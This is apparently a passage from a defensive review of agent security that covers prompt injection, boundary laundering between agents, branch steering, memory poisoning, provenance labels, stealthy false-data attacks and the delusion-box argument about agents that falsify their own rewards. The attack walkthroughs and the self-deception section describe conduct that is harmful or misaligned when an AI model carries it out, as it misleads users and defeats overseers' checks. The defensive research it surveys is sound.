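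Debenedetti and colleagues had a similar payment case in their tests of CaMeL, but placed it outside their threat model, the attacks a system is meant to stop. This threat model seems to describe fairly what the design can guarantee, but it excludes a common form of fraud.

### What the protection costs

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. When Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks on, none did, whether or not the agent used FIDES. The checks also stopped many honest tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the agents completed these percentages of tasks when nobody was attacking:

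| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Many of the banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

Narisetty and colleagues cite the original result for CaMeL, which completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used between 2.7 and 2.9 times as many tokens. But the drop in completed tasks depends heavily on the policies. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with another when its policies were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on.

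In 97 of 144 combinations of user task and attack, the plan alone could stop the attack, because the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would normally never contain. In the other 47, which include paying an invoice, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, so only a policy on the data could help.

A plan can also give the attacker more options than the user intended. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Anyone who controlled the file's contents could then choose which tool to run, and an attack succeeded with policies turned off.

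Stronger models cope better with planning in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on a benchmark of multi-agent industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because an agent learned partway through that it needed an extra step but couldn't change its plan.

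CaMeL also helps strong models less, at least on standard tests. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, while attacks on the older GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

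### Restricting combinations of permissions

A simpler approach is to limit which permissions an agent has at the same time. Willison calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta", because an agent with all three can read a planted command and send private data to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* generalises this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

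- it processes untrusted inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The upload agent has all three, since it reads email, holds the sales file and sends the file to a web address. To follow the rule, its owner could stop it from reading email in the session that uploads the file. This would prevent a forged notice from redirecting that night's upload, but it would also block a genuine change of address.

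This rule is easier to apply than labels because nobody has to track individual values, but the properties can be hard to separate. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) points out that an inbox contains both untrusted spam and private messages. An agent that can read the inbox therefore has two of the properties, and there is no obvious way to give it only one.

The rule also permits some harmful combinations. An agent that reads strangers' posts and publishes a newsletter may have no private data, but a forged post can lead it to publish a false story. The rule is better at preventing data theft than at preventing action on false information.

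### How untrusted data got through in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents, each protected by CaMeL, can be insecure when they work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The coordinator gets the applications from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarise them, and sends a messaging agent the instruction "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary.

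An attacker has planted a command in the database to email the data to an outside address. The command doesn't affect the first two agents' plans, but the messaging agent treats the coordinator's whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted command and adds an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

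Multi-CaMeL sends the instruction and the data separately. The messaging agent's privileged model receives an instruction to send the provided content, but not the content itself. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. A false statement in a job application would still reach Julie, because it is sent as part of the data.

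Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL assigns labels. Suppose a program starts with a trusted variable, `urgent = True`, and sets it to false if the email doesn't call the bill urgent. If the email calls it urgent, the program never changes the variable, so it keeps its trusted label even though the email determined its value. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. Better software can fix both problems, and their own language prevents errors of this kind.

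Plans that depend on what the agent observes create a more fundamental weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches, such as "if a cookie banner is visible, close it". The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that look at the screen before every action.

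An attacker can't add a branch to the plan but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement look like a cookie banner. The quarantined model misidentified it as a banner, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. This attack, which they call *branch steering*, needs only a false observation about something the plan already allows for, not a command. The upload agent would have this weakness if its plan included "if the service has moved, use the new address".

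*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence called COBRA, which sets limits in advance on what each branch may do and checks the agent's web requests and tool calls against them. A branch for closing a cookie banner, for instance, would not need to open a new website. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four existing security benchmarks.

### Which attacks the separation covers

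Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted attacks on agents into six categories in *AI Agent Traps* (2026). As The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* explains, each category targets a different part of how an agent works: its perception, reasoning, memory or actions, its dealings with other agents, or the person who supervises it. For the invoice agent, separating commands from data would help with some of these much more than others:

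| Target | Example | Effect of separating commands from data |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Text invisible to the user orders the agent to forward the inbox | Blocks the order, but the text can still distort what the quarantined model reports |
| Reasoning | The invoice gives a false account number | Lets it through as data |
| Memory | The agent stores the false number and uses it next month | Helps only if the stored number keeps its untrusted label and a policy checks it |
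| Action | The email tells the agent to pay a second bill | Blocks it, unless the plan already allows more payments |
| Other agents | One agent passes the planted order to another as a request | Blocks it only if the agents keep instructions and data apart |
| Human supervisor | A misleading summary persuades the user to approve the payment | Doesn't help |

The last row matters because these systems often rely on the supervisor. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL and similar systems ask the user to approve any action that untrusted data has to determine. An attacker can then target the user, who may also tire of reading requests and approve them automatically. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading text from what CaMeL protects against, so the summary the user relies on may also be false.

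### Policies that limit the harm of false facts

Defenders of this approach can reply that the same checks can cover false facts if someone writes the right policies. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written rules into checks on tool calls, gives an AgentDojo case much like the invoice. A user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the file contains a message, written as if by the user, with instructions to pay a stranger's account. The agent tries to send $50. NOMOS blocks the payment because the user hasn't named the recipient and the user's account has never paid them.

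That rule doesn't depend on why the agent chose the recipient, so it would also stop a payment to Northgate's false account number. It would delay a genuine first payment to a new supplier too, until the user confirmed the account.

A limit on payment amounts caps losses even when the recipient passes the check. If the agent may pay out at most $500 a day without approval, and someone reviews the payments every week, forged invoices can cost at most $3,500 before that review. The owner has to decide how much loss is acceptable, but doesn't need to estimate how likely a forgery is, which the Bayesian calculation required.

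Such limits have to cover every way of doing harm, and some are easy to miss. In another NOMOS case, the agent prepared a $0 transfer with the user's scheduled payments written in the subject line. A limit on amounts wouldn't stop this transfer, since the attacker wants the information, not the money.

There is some evidence that rules of this kind are hard to bypass. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, using a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Progent uses a language model to update the permissions as the agent works, and they then wrote an attack designed to make that model approve the harmful action. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but it may have been weak, because disguising the command as harmless also made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also cut the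 share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%.

The strongest protection for the invoice is a policy that the agent must take the account number from the company's own list of suppliers. The agent can still learn from the email that a bill is due. With CaMeL's labels, the interpreter could enforce this policy by rejecting any recipient that came from an email. The false number would then have no effect, and the agent could pay genuine invoices from known suppliers.

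However, suppliers sometimes change banks, and they usually announce it by email. An attacker who can't redirect one invoice can send a notice that Northgate has a new account. If the company adds that account to the list, every later payment to Northgate will go to the attacker and be labeled as trusted. Whoever updates the list has to check the change some other way, for example by calling Northgate on a phone number the company had before the notice arrived.

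## Recording each claim with its source

A supplier list that holds only names and account numbers can't show that one of the numbers came from an unconfirmed email. Several recent designs for agent memory therefore store each claim with its source. When the upload notice arrives, the agent stores "at 18:04, an email from this account stated that the address had moved" rather than "the address has moved". The stored record is true even if the notice is a forgery. The agent then uses all its records together to work out what to believe about the address.

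Records like this let the agent revise its beliefs. For example, the agent that received one notice by email and another on the service's status page reached a belief of 0.79 that the old address was deprecated. If it later learns that an attacker controlled the email account, it can discount that record and recalculate from the status page alone, which supports 0.31. An agent that had stored only "the address has moved" would have nothing to recalculate from. *Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system built on this principle. The system never rewrites the original evidence, but it can revise or reject beliefs derived from it, and each belief links to its source.

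### What a record needs

| Field | Entry for the first upload notice |
|---|---|
| Content | The old upload address is retired, and a new one replaces it |
| Channel | The company's email account |
| Time | Dated 17:58, received 18:04 |
| Authority | May inform the agent, but may not decide where files go |
| Depends on | No other record |
| Verified | Not yet |

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) covers about half of these fields. It gives each item an origin, a creation time that nobody can change, and a pointer to the evidence for it. *TRACE* (2026) separately records whether a later event has made a claim out of date. In its example, the agent can still trace a genuine booking confirmation to the airline or hotel, but the confirmation no longer applies because someone has cancelled the booking.

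The dependence field prevents double counting. If the status page copied its text from the email, the two notices count as one and the belief should be 0.31, not 0.79. The agent's own summaries need this field too. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) warns that when an agent repeatedly retrieves and summarises its memories, an unsupported claim can appear to corroborate itself.

Recording dependence also lets the agent withdraw a claim properly, because it can find everything it concluded from that claim. However, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across its stored memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and model parameters, and treats revising them all together as an open problem.

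### Calculating beliefs outside the language model

A language model can have a complete set of records and still weigh them badly, for instance because their order or wording affects its output. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program does the weighing by updating the belief state with Bayes' rule after each action and observation. The language model then chooses an action. Its input contains only the possible states and their probabilities, not the earlier messages, so two histories that justify the same beliefs produce the same input.

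They tested the engine with GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in acting under uncertainty. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the safe door 85% of the time. After a single sound, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). Two sounds that agree raise the probability that the door is safe to 0.97, and opening it then gains about 6.7 points on average, so the agent should listen again after the first sound.

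| What the language model received | Opened the safe door | Average number of times it chose to listen | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest sound | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Its own written summary of its beliefs | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Probabilities from the engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 |

When asked to describe its beliefs in words, the model still opened a door immediately every time. When given the probabilities, it usually gathered more evidence first. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in a separate run with the same settings, the engine's agent opened the safe door in only 21 of 25 episodes and scored −9.2 on average.

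The second task was an attack on a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, which gives 64 possible states. The agent with the written summary had the highest average score (7.9, compared with −2.8 for the engine), though the margins of error were wide and overlapped heavily. The results therefore don't fully support the abstract's claim that the engine improves returns on both tasks. Chattopadhayay and Halder also had the budget to run only two of the six comparison methods they had planned, and they left out the established planning algorithms.

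The engine needs a correct model of the environment, including how likely each observation is in each state. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if this model is wrong. This is a serious limitation where forgery is possible. Given only the honest rates for the upload service, the engine would turn the notice into a belief of 0.83 without flagging a problem. It would reach 0.31 only if someone added the forger to the model. To treat repeated notices correctly, the model must also track whether an attacker controls the account, which makes four possible states instead of two. The engine flags any observation that is impossible under its model, but a well-forged notice looks like one the service might have sent.

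The agent also needs a way to turn the text of an email into one of the observations on the engine's list. It will probably use a language model for this, which an attacker can try to mislead.

### Trust scores for sources

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorisation in language-model agents, propose something that needs no model of the environment. They give the agent's beliefs a trust score between 0 and 1:

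$$T_B \approx t_{\text{prov}} \cdot t_{\text{conf}} \cdot t_{\text{cons}}$$

The first factor, provenance, is based on where the information came from. System prompts and authenticated users rank highest, and unverified third parties rank lowest. In between, an internal document ranks above the open internet, and an internal tool ranks above an outside one. The second factor measures how certain the language model is, based on the probabilities it gives its own output. The third, consistency, measures whether the model reaches the same conclusion when it reasons through the question several times.

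The agent multiplies this score by a similar one for its planned action, then divides by the action's risk. It acts if the result is high, asks the user if it is middling, and refuses if it is low.

The certainty and consistency factors may catch claims the model made up, but they do little to catch forgeries. If a forged notice is clearly written, the model can extract its claims with high certainty and reach the same conclusion on every reading. Only the provenance factor would lower the score. The formula also has no term for whether two sources are independent.

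The agent also has to work out what is probably true, because a trust score isn't a belief. If the agent doesn't trust the notice at all, it should go back to whatever its other records support, which here is 0.05. The score may still be useful for deciding when to ask a person.

### When a claim outlives its source label

In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets a false claim into an agent's stored memory, where it can affect later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, has the attacker alter a tool's output during one session. The agent writes what it learned to memory when that session ends, and may retrieve the false claim in later sessions. The attacker doesn't change the memory software, the user's requests or any later tool output.

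TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains hidden text naming "ABC Travel Support" as the official provider for emergency bookings. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company. By then the page is no longer in view, and the claim looks like the assistant's own knowledge.

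A 2025 attack called MINJA showed that an attacker may need only ordinary queries to plant false records in an agent's memory. TechRadar reports that MINJA did this more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's aim more than 70% of the time, on models including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Later researchers cautioned that these figures came from idealised conditions.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested newer models. Their attacker hides text in a document to make the assistant store a false memory about its user. In one example, which is close to the upload notice, the false memory is that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular address. They tested separately whether the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and then acts on it.

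GPT-5.5 stored the false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence its actions. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers tested the stages separately, so this range doesn't depend on how easily a model accepts false memories. A model that rarely stores a false claim may still act on one that enters its memory another way.

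These attacks contain instructions to save something, which a filter might detect. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) instead used plain false statements, such as a short exchange in which the assistant tells the user they have 15 Spotify playlists when they have 20. On LongMemEval, a standard set of questions about long chat histories, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%, although false statements made up only 1.2% of the stored memories. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test blocked none of the 360 false memories. To detect that 15 was wrong, the filter would have needed the correct number.

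In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) also found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. Agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit.

Ordinary memory software can remove the source of a claim. Many agents have a language model condense conversations into short notes, and store those instead of the full conversations. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give an example in which a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow in future, and the note then describes this as the user's own practice. When the small model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, such attacks led to an unauthorised action in 93% of the synthetic test cases.

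An agent's memory can mislead it even without an attacker. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with conversations that mentioned early on that an employee named Alice was an administrator. She later lost that status in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept a note stating as fact that she had been promoted, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent controlling access then granted requests she wasn't entitled to make in 69% of cases with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the same conversation included her loss of status, both products updated the note and the agent granted none of these requests.

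Kwon also tested whether it helps to tell the model where a claim came from. Five models received the false claim that Alice was an administrator, worded in different ways. Adding "a user states" made a clear difference for only one model. Calling the claim probable or a rumour cut the wrongly granted requests from 81% to between 0% and 40%. So the models responded mainly to how confident a claim sounded, which an attacker can choose. This is a problem for any design that writes the source beside each claim and relies on the model to take the source into account.

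### Making the source label count

The alternative is for ordinary software to enforce the labels. Xu and colleagues rank sources in six levels: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. When the agent condenses several observations $o_1, o_2, \dots$ into a note, each claim $q$ in it gets no more authority than the weakest observation supporting it:

$$\text{auth}(q) \le \min_i \text{auth}(o_i)$$

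Only a recorded event, such as the user clicking to confirm, can raise a memory's trust level. Before each tool call, a program finds the memories that supplied the call's details and compares their trust levels with the call's risk. An external memory is enough for looking something up, but buying or sending something or changing a password needs the user's confirmation. The new upload address would count as external because it came from an email, so the agent couldn't send the sales file there until the user confirmed it.

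No unauthorised high-risk action got past this check in their tests, which follows almost directly from the rule if the labels are right. Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that labels are easy to launder if the software infers them from a claim's content or history, because an attacker can pass the claim through the agent's own summary or have a trusted tool repeat it. The software therefore has to fix the label according to the channel when the claim first arrives. Xu and colleagues try to prevent the second trick by giving a trusted tool's output the level of whatever the tool read.

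Labels can also influence which memories the agent retrieves, but Karunanidhi found it hard to set their weight. Karunanidhi's memory system ranked memories by combining their similarity to the question with a bonus for coming from a trusted channel. At the default setting, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false memories resembled the questions closely enough to gain 0.32 in similarity, so the defence had no measurable effect.

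A larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when most untrusted memories were harmless but irrelevant. When the true answers came from untrusted channels, however, the system didn't retrieve them for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted memories retrieved, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this.

### When to check a claim

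The last field in the record, whether anyone has verified the claim, is the one an agent can fill in for itself. Kwon's results suggest that this is worth doing. Labelling a memory "unverified" helped only some models. Telling models not to trust the memory made them refer every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. But when three of the models could also consult a reliable staff directory, they made every decision correctly without referring any to a person.

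Checking takes time, though, so the agent has to decide when it is worthwhile. Suppose that sending the file to a retired address fails harmlessly but causes a delay, which counts as a loss of 5. Sending it to a forged address counts as a loss of 100, and a reliable check, such as phoning the service on a number the company already had, counts as a loss of 1. If $p$ is the probability the agent assigns to the old address being retired, the expected loss is $5p$ for using the old address and $100(1-p)$ for using the new one.

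| Evidence | Belief in "deprecated" | Use old address | Use new address | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0.05 | **0.25** | 95 | 1 |
| One notice | 0.31 | 1.55 | 69 | **1** |
| Two notices, independent channels | 0.79 | 3.95 | 21 | **1** |
| Two notices, trusting every channel | 0.998 | 4.99 | **0.2** | 1 |

Checking is the best option whenever the agent's belief that the notice is true is between 0.2 and 0.99. The agent should therefore check both at 0.31, when it thinks the notice is probably false, and at 0.79, when it thinks the notice is probably true. The agent that trusts every channel skips the check and sends the file to the new address.

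This makes the guess about the attacker less important. The belief after one notice fell from 0.83 with no chance of an attacker to 0.31 with a 10% chance, but checking is the best choice throughout that range. With these costs, it remains the best choice until the chance of an attacker reaches about 18%. Above that, the notice is such weak evidence that the agent should keep using the old address without checking.

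The check has to be very reliable, however. If it gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, a confirmation of the move raises a belief of 0.31 only to about 0.90. Without a further check, the new address is worth using only above 0.95, so the agent would keep using the old one whatever the result, and the check would be a waste. If the belief starts at 0.79, the same check is worth doing, because a confirmation raises the belief to 0.99. Replying to the email to ask whether it is genuine would be useless in either case, since anyone who forged the notice could also forge the answer.

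After checking a claim, the agent should record the result, the date and the channel it used. It then doesn't need to phone the service every night, and if the phone number later turns out to be wrong, it can find the decisions that relied on that number.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

An agent's history also contains its own statements and actions, and it can mistake these for information about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how this happens using an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to have the prize. A model learns by watching an expert who knows which box has the prize and always opens it.

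While the model is only watching, the expert's choice is perfect evidence. If the expert opens box 1, then

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opens 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert by opening each box half the time, and happens to pick box 1. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one.

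The formula goes wrong because the expert's choice depended on the location of the prize, and the model's didn't. Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's own action as an *intervention*, written $do(a)$. An intervention cuts the link between an action and its usual causes, so choosing a box leaves the belief unchanged:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{opens 1})) = 0.5$$

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. In the paper's general formula, the probability of the observation counts as evidence about the hidden state, but the probability of the agent's own action doesn't.

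The upload agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it learned from the records of employees who changed the address only after phoning the service. In those records, the address changed only when the old one had been retired. If the agent then switches addresses on a guess and later reads in its log that the file went to the new address, it may conclude that someone had confirmed the move and raise its belief from 0.31 to 1 because of its own guess.

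The Bayesian update given earlier avoids this, because it uses the agent's action only to predict what happens next. A model that continues a transcript doesn't automatically separate the agent's actions from its observations, but it can if the record names the agent as the source of its own statements and actions. The agent also has to know what causes what, as Ortega and colleagues stress. If the agent retired the old address itself, its action would be evidence that the address is retired.

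### Agents that falsify their own observations

In all the earlier examples, someone other than the agent forged the observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent that can alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box* between the agent and its environment. The agent can program the box to replace each incoming observation with anything it likes, or leave the box alone and receive the real observations.

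They first consider a reinforcement-learning agent whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1. If the box exists, the agent can set every reward to 1. Let $P$ be the agent's belief that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

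$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists. An upload agent rewarded for each delivery receipt it observes would have the same incentive to write the receipts itself.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations can produce them, and one that tries to predict its observations can make them all the same. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside environment from observations it wrote itself. But most agents have jobs other than gathering knowledge.

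Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of the state of the world instead of its observations. The agent first learns a model $q$ of the environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores each possible history $z$ of the model's hidden states, and weights the scores by their probabilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

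The upload agent's score would then depend on the probability that the file had reached the right place. The agent couldn't raise that probability by writing its own receipt, because it would know who wrote the receipt.

Hibbard gives an example in which the environment has three true-or-false variables and the agent can see two of them. The agent earns a point each time it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a regular cycle, with a 1% chance of a deviation at each step. The agent can overwrite what it sees, but it would then miss the deviations and guess less accurately, so it leaves its observations alone.

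Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives examples rather than a proof that covers a broad class of agents. In the first example, the agent has an interest in accurate observations because the environment deviates from its cycle. If the environment were perfectly predictable, the agent could stop looking once it had learned the cycle. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something in that model. Hibbard accepts that the method requires an accurate model, but argues that agents without one will fail seriously in much simpler ways.

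Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, agree that Hibbard's agents don't falsify their rewards, but they consider the main drawback to be that someone must write the goal by hand. A goal like making people happy is hard to specify, particularly in terms of a neural network's internal states. Their agent instead treats rewards as evidence about a goal it doesn't fully know.

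To keep that evidence reliable, they allow only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to see match those it would predict from its current beliefs about the goal. For example, a chess program that doesn't yet know which positions are wins might consider tampering with its reward sensor. It would then expect to see the maximum reward every time, but its beliefs about chess would lead it to predict a mixture. Because these predictions don't match, the rule forbids the tampering. It remains an open question how to build an agent whose two sets of predictions match when it hasn't tampered with anything.

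These designs remove an agent's reason to deceive itself, but an outsider can still forge the delivery receipt. Hibbard's upload agent would be worse off if it believed a forged receipt, so it has a reason to look for forgeries, but the design gives it no way to recognise them.

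## Can a forgery be recognised from the observations alone?

Whether an agent can recognise a forgery from its observations alone depends mainly on what the attacker knows about the system and how much of it the attacker controls. Of the approaches described so far, comparing sources relies on false readings conflicting with true ones, while authentication and limits on authority matter most if a good forgery can look just like a real observation. Researchers studying power grids, reinforcement learning and industrial control have worked out when forgeries can be detected and when they can't.

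### False readings that agree with each other

The operators of a power grid can't observe its whole state directly. They place meters around the grid, and a computer uses the readings to estimate quantities such as the voltage angle at each junction. The computer also checks for bad readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, show how an attacker can change the estimate and still pass this check. (They presented a first version of the attack in 2009.)

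They use a linear model with $m$ meters and $n$ state variables:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of readings, $x$ is the true state, and $e$ is ordinary measurement error. The matrix $H$ describes what each meter would read in each state, like $C$ in Fawzi and colleagues' model. The computer finds the state $\hat x$ that fits the readings best. The *residual*, $z - H\hat x$, is the difference between the actual readings and the readings $\hat x$ would produce. The computer raises an alarm if the residual is larger than measurement error would normally make it.

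Now suppose that the attacker chooses a false change $c$ to the state and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The meters would show exactly these changes if the state had really moved by $c$. The estimate therefore moves by $c$ too, and the residual stays the same:

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x$$

For example, suppose that three meters measure $x$, $y$ and $x+y$, and that the true values are $x = 3$ and $y = 4$.

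| Readings of $x$, $y$ and $x+y$ | Best estimate of $x$ and $y$ | Mismatch at each meter |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 (true) | 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 7 (attacker changes one meter) | 4.33 and 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 5, 4, 9 (attacker changes two meters) | 5 and 4 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 7 (attacker changes a different two) | 5 and 2 | 0 |

If an attacker changes only one meter, this creates three mismatches of the same size, so the computer can detect a problem but can't identify which meter is false. An attacker who changes two meters can make the readings fit a false state perfectly.

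Protecting any two of these meters blocks every attack of this kind. To keep the readings consistent, the attacker has to change them by $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_1 + c_2$. If any two of these changes are zero, the third is too, so an attacker who can't touch two of the meters can't change the other one without making the readings inconsistent. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) gives the general rule that protecting a "basic" set of measurements, meaning just enough meters to determine the state on their own, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks.

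Without that protection, an attacker may need to control only a few meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually set one state variable to a chosen false value by controlling only 10. However, the attacker also has to know $H$, which depends on the grid's layout. The layout changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Liu and colleagues add that their linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and that experienced operators might notice an anomaly that the automatic check misses.

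### Forgeries that leave no statistical trace

The residual check uses one set of readings at a time. An agent that remembers its whole history can also detect that a position has jumped or that notices are arriving too often. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attacker would have to do to get past the best possible check of that history.

They treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Let $P(h)$ be the probability of a history $h$ of observations and actions when there is no attacker, and $Q(h)$ its probability under attack. Suppose that a detector raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ and misses an attack with probability $\beta$. Every detector must then satisfy

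$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; \sum_h P(h)\log\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}$$

The right-hand side is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much the two distributions differ. An *illusory attack* lowers the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping this divergence below a chosen limit.

For example, with a divergence of 0.1 (using natural logarithms) and a false alarm rate of 3%, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacks. But the divergence adds up over independent episodes. After 20 episodes it reaches 2, and the limit rises to about 89%. In a *perfect* illusory attack, the divergence is exactly zero, so any detector raises the alarm equally often with and without an attacker, no matter how long it runs.

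Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step environment that starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions, and the episode ends. The average returns they give fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and 0 for a wrong action. With these rewards and no attacker, the agent earns an average of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 by choosing the right action in each state.

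An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts this to 0. But the agent now sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and over enough episodes it could notice. A perfect attacker always shows B when the true state is A, but shows A only half the time when the true state is B:

| True state | State shown | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
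| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent sees A one-third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, exactly as it would without an attacker. It earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so staying hidden limits the harm the attacker can do, but only slightly.

With these rewards, the agent could do better by ignoring its observations. If it always took the right action for A, it would earn 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 whatever the attacker showed it. But its observations give it no reason to do this, so any reason to suspect a forgery has to come from elsewhere.

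Staying hidden would also limit how often a forger could send the upload notice. With the rates used earlier, an honest email account delivers such a notice with probability 0.0545, or about one time in eighteen. To avoid detection, the forger would have to block genuine notices and send false ones only often enough to keep the overall rate the same. A notice that does arrive is then more convincing, because the probability of an attacker stays at 0.10 instead of rising to 0.67. The belief in "deprecated" becomes 0.74 instead of 0.31.

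### Tests with detectors and people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried these attacks on agents in four simulated control tasks. They used a detector trained on normal episodes and set it to raise false alarms in about 3% of them. They trained some illusory attackers by reinforcement learning. For the perfect attack, they showed the agent a mirror image of the true starting state, then simulated what would follow from that false state given the agent's actions.

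The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm, followed by the agent's average reward. The ordinary attack uses the learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. The size of each change was limited for that attack and the learned illusory attack, but not for the perfect one.

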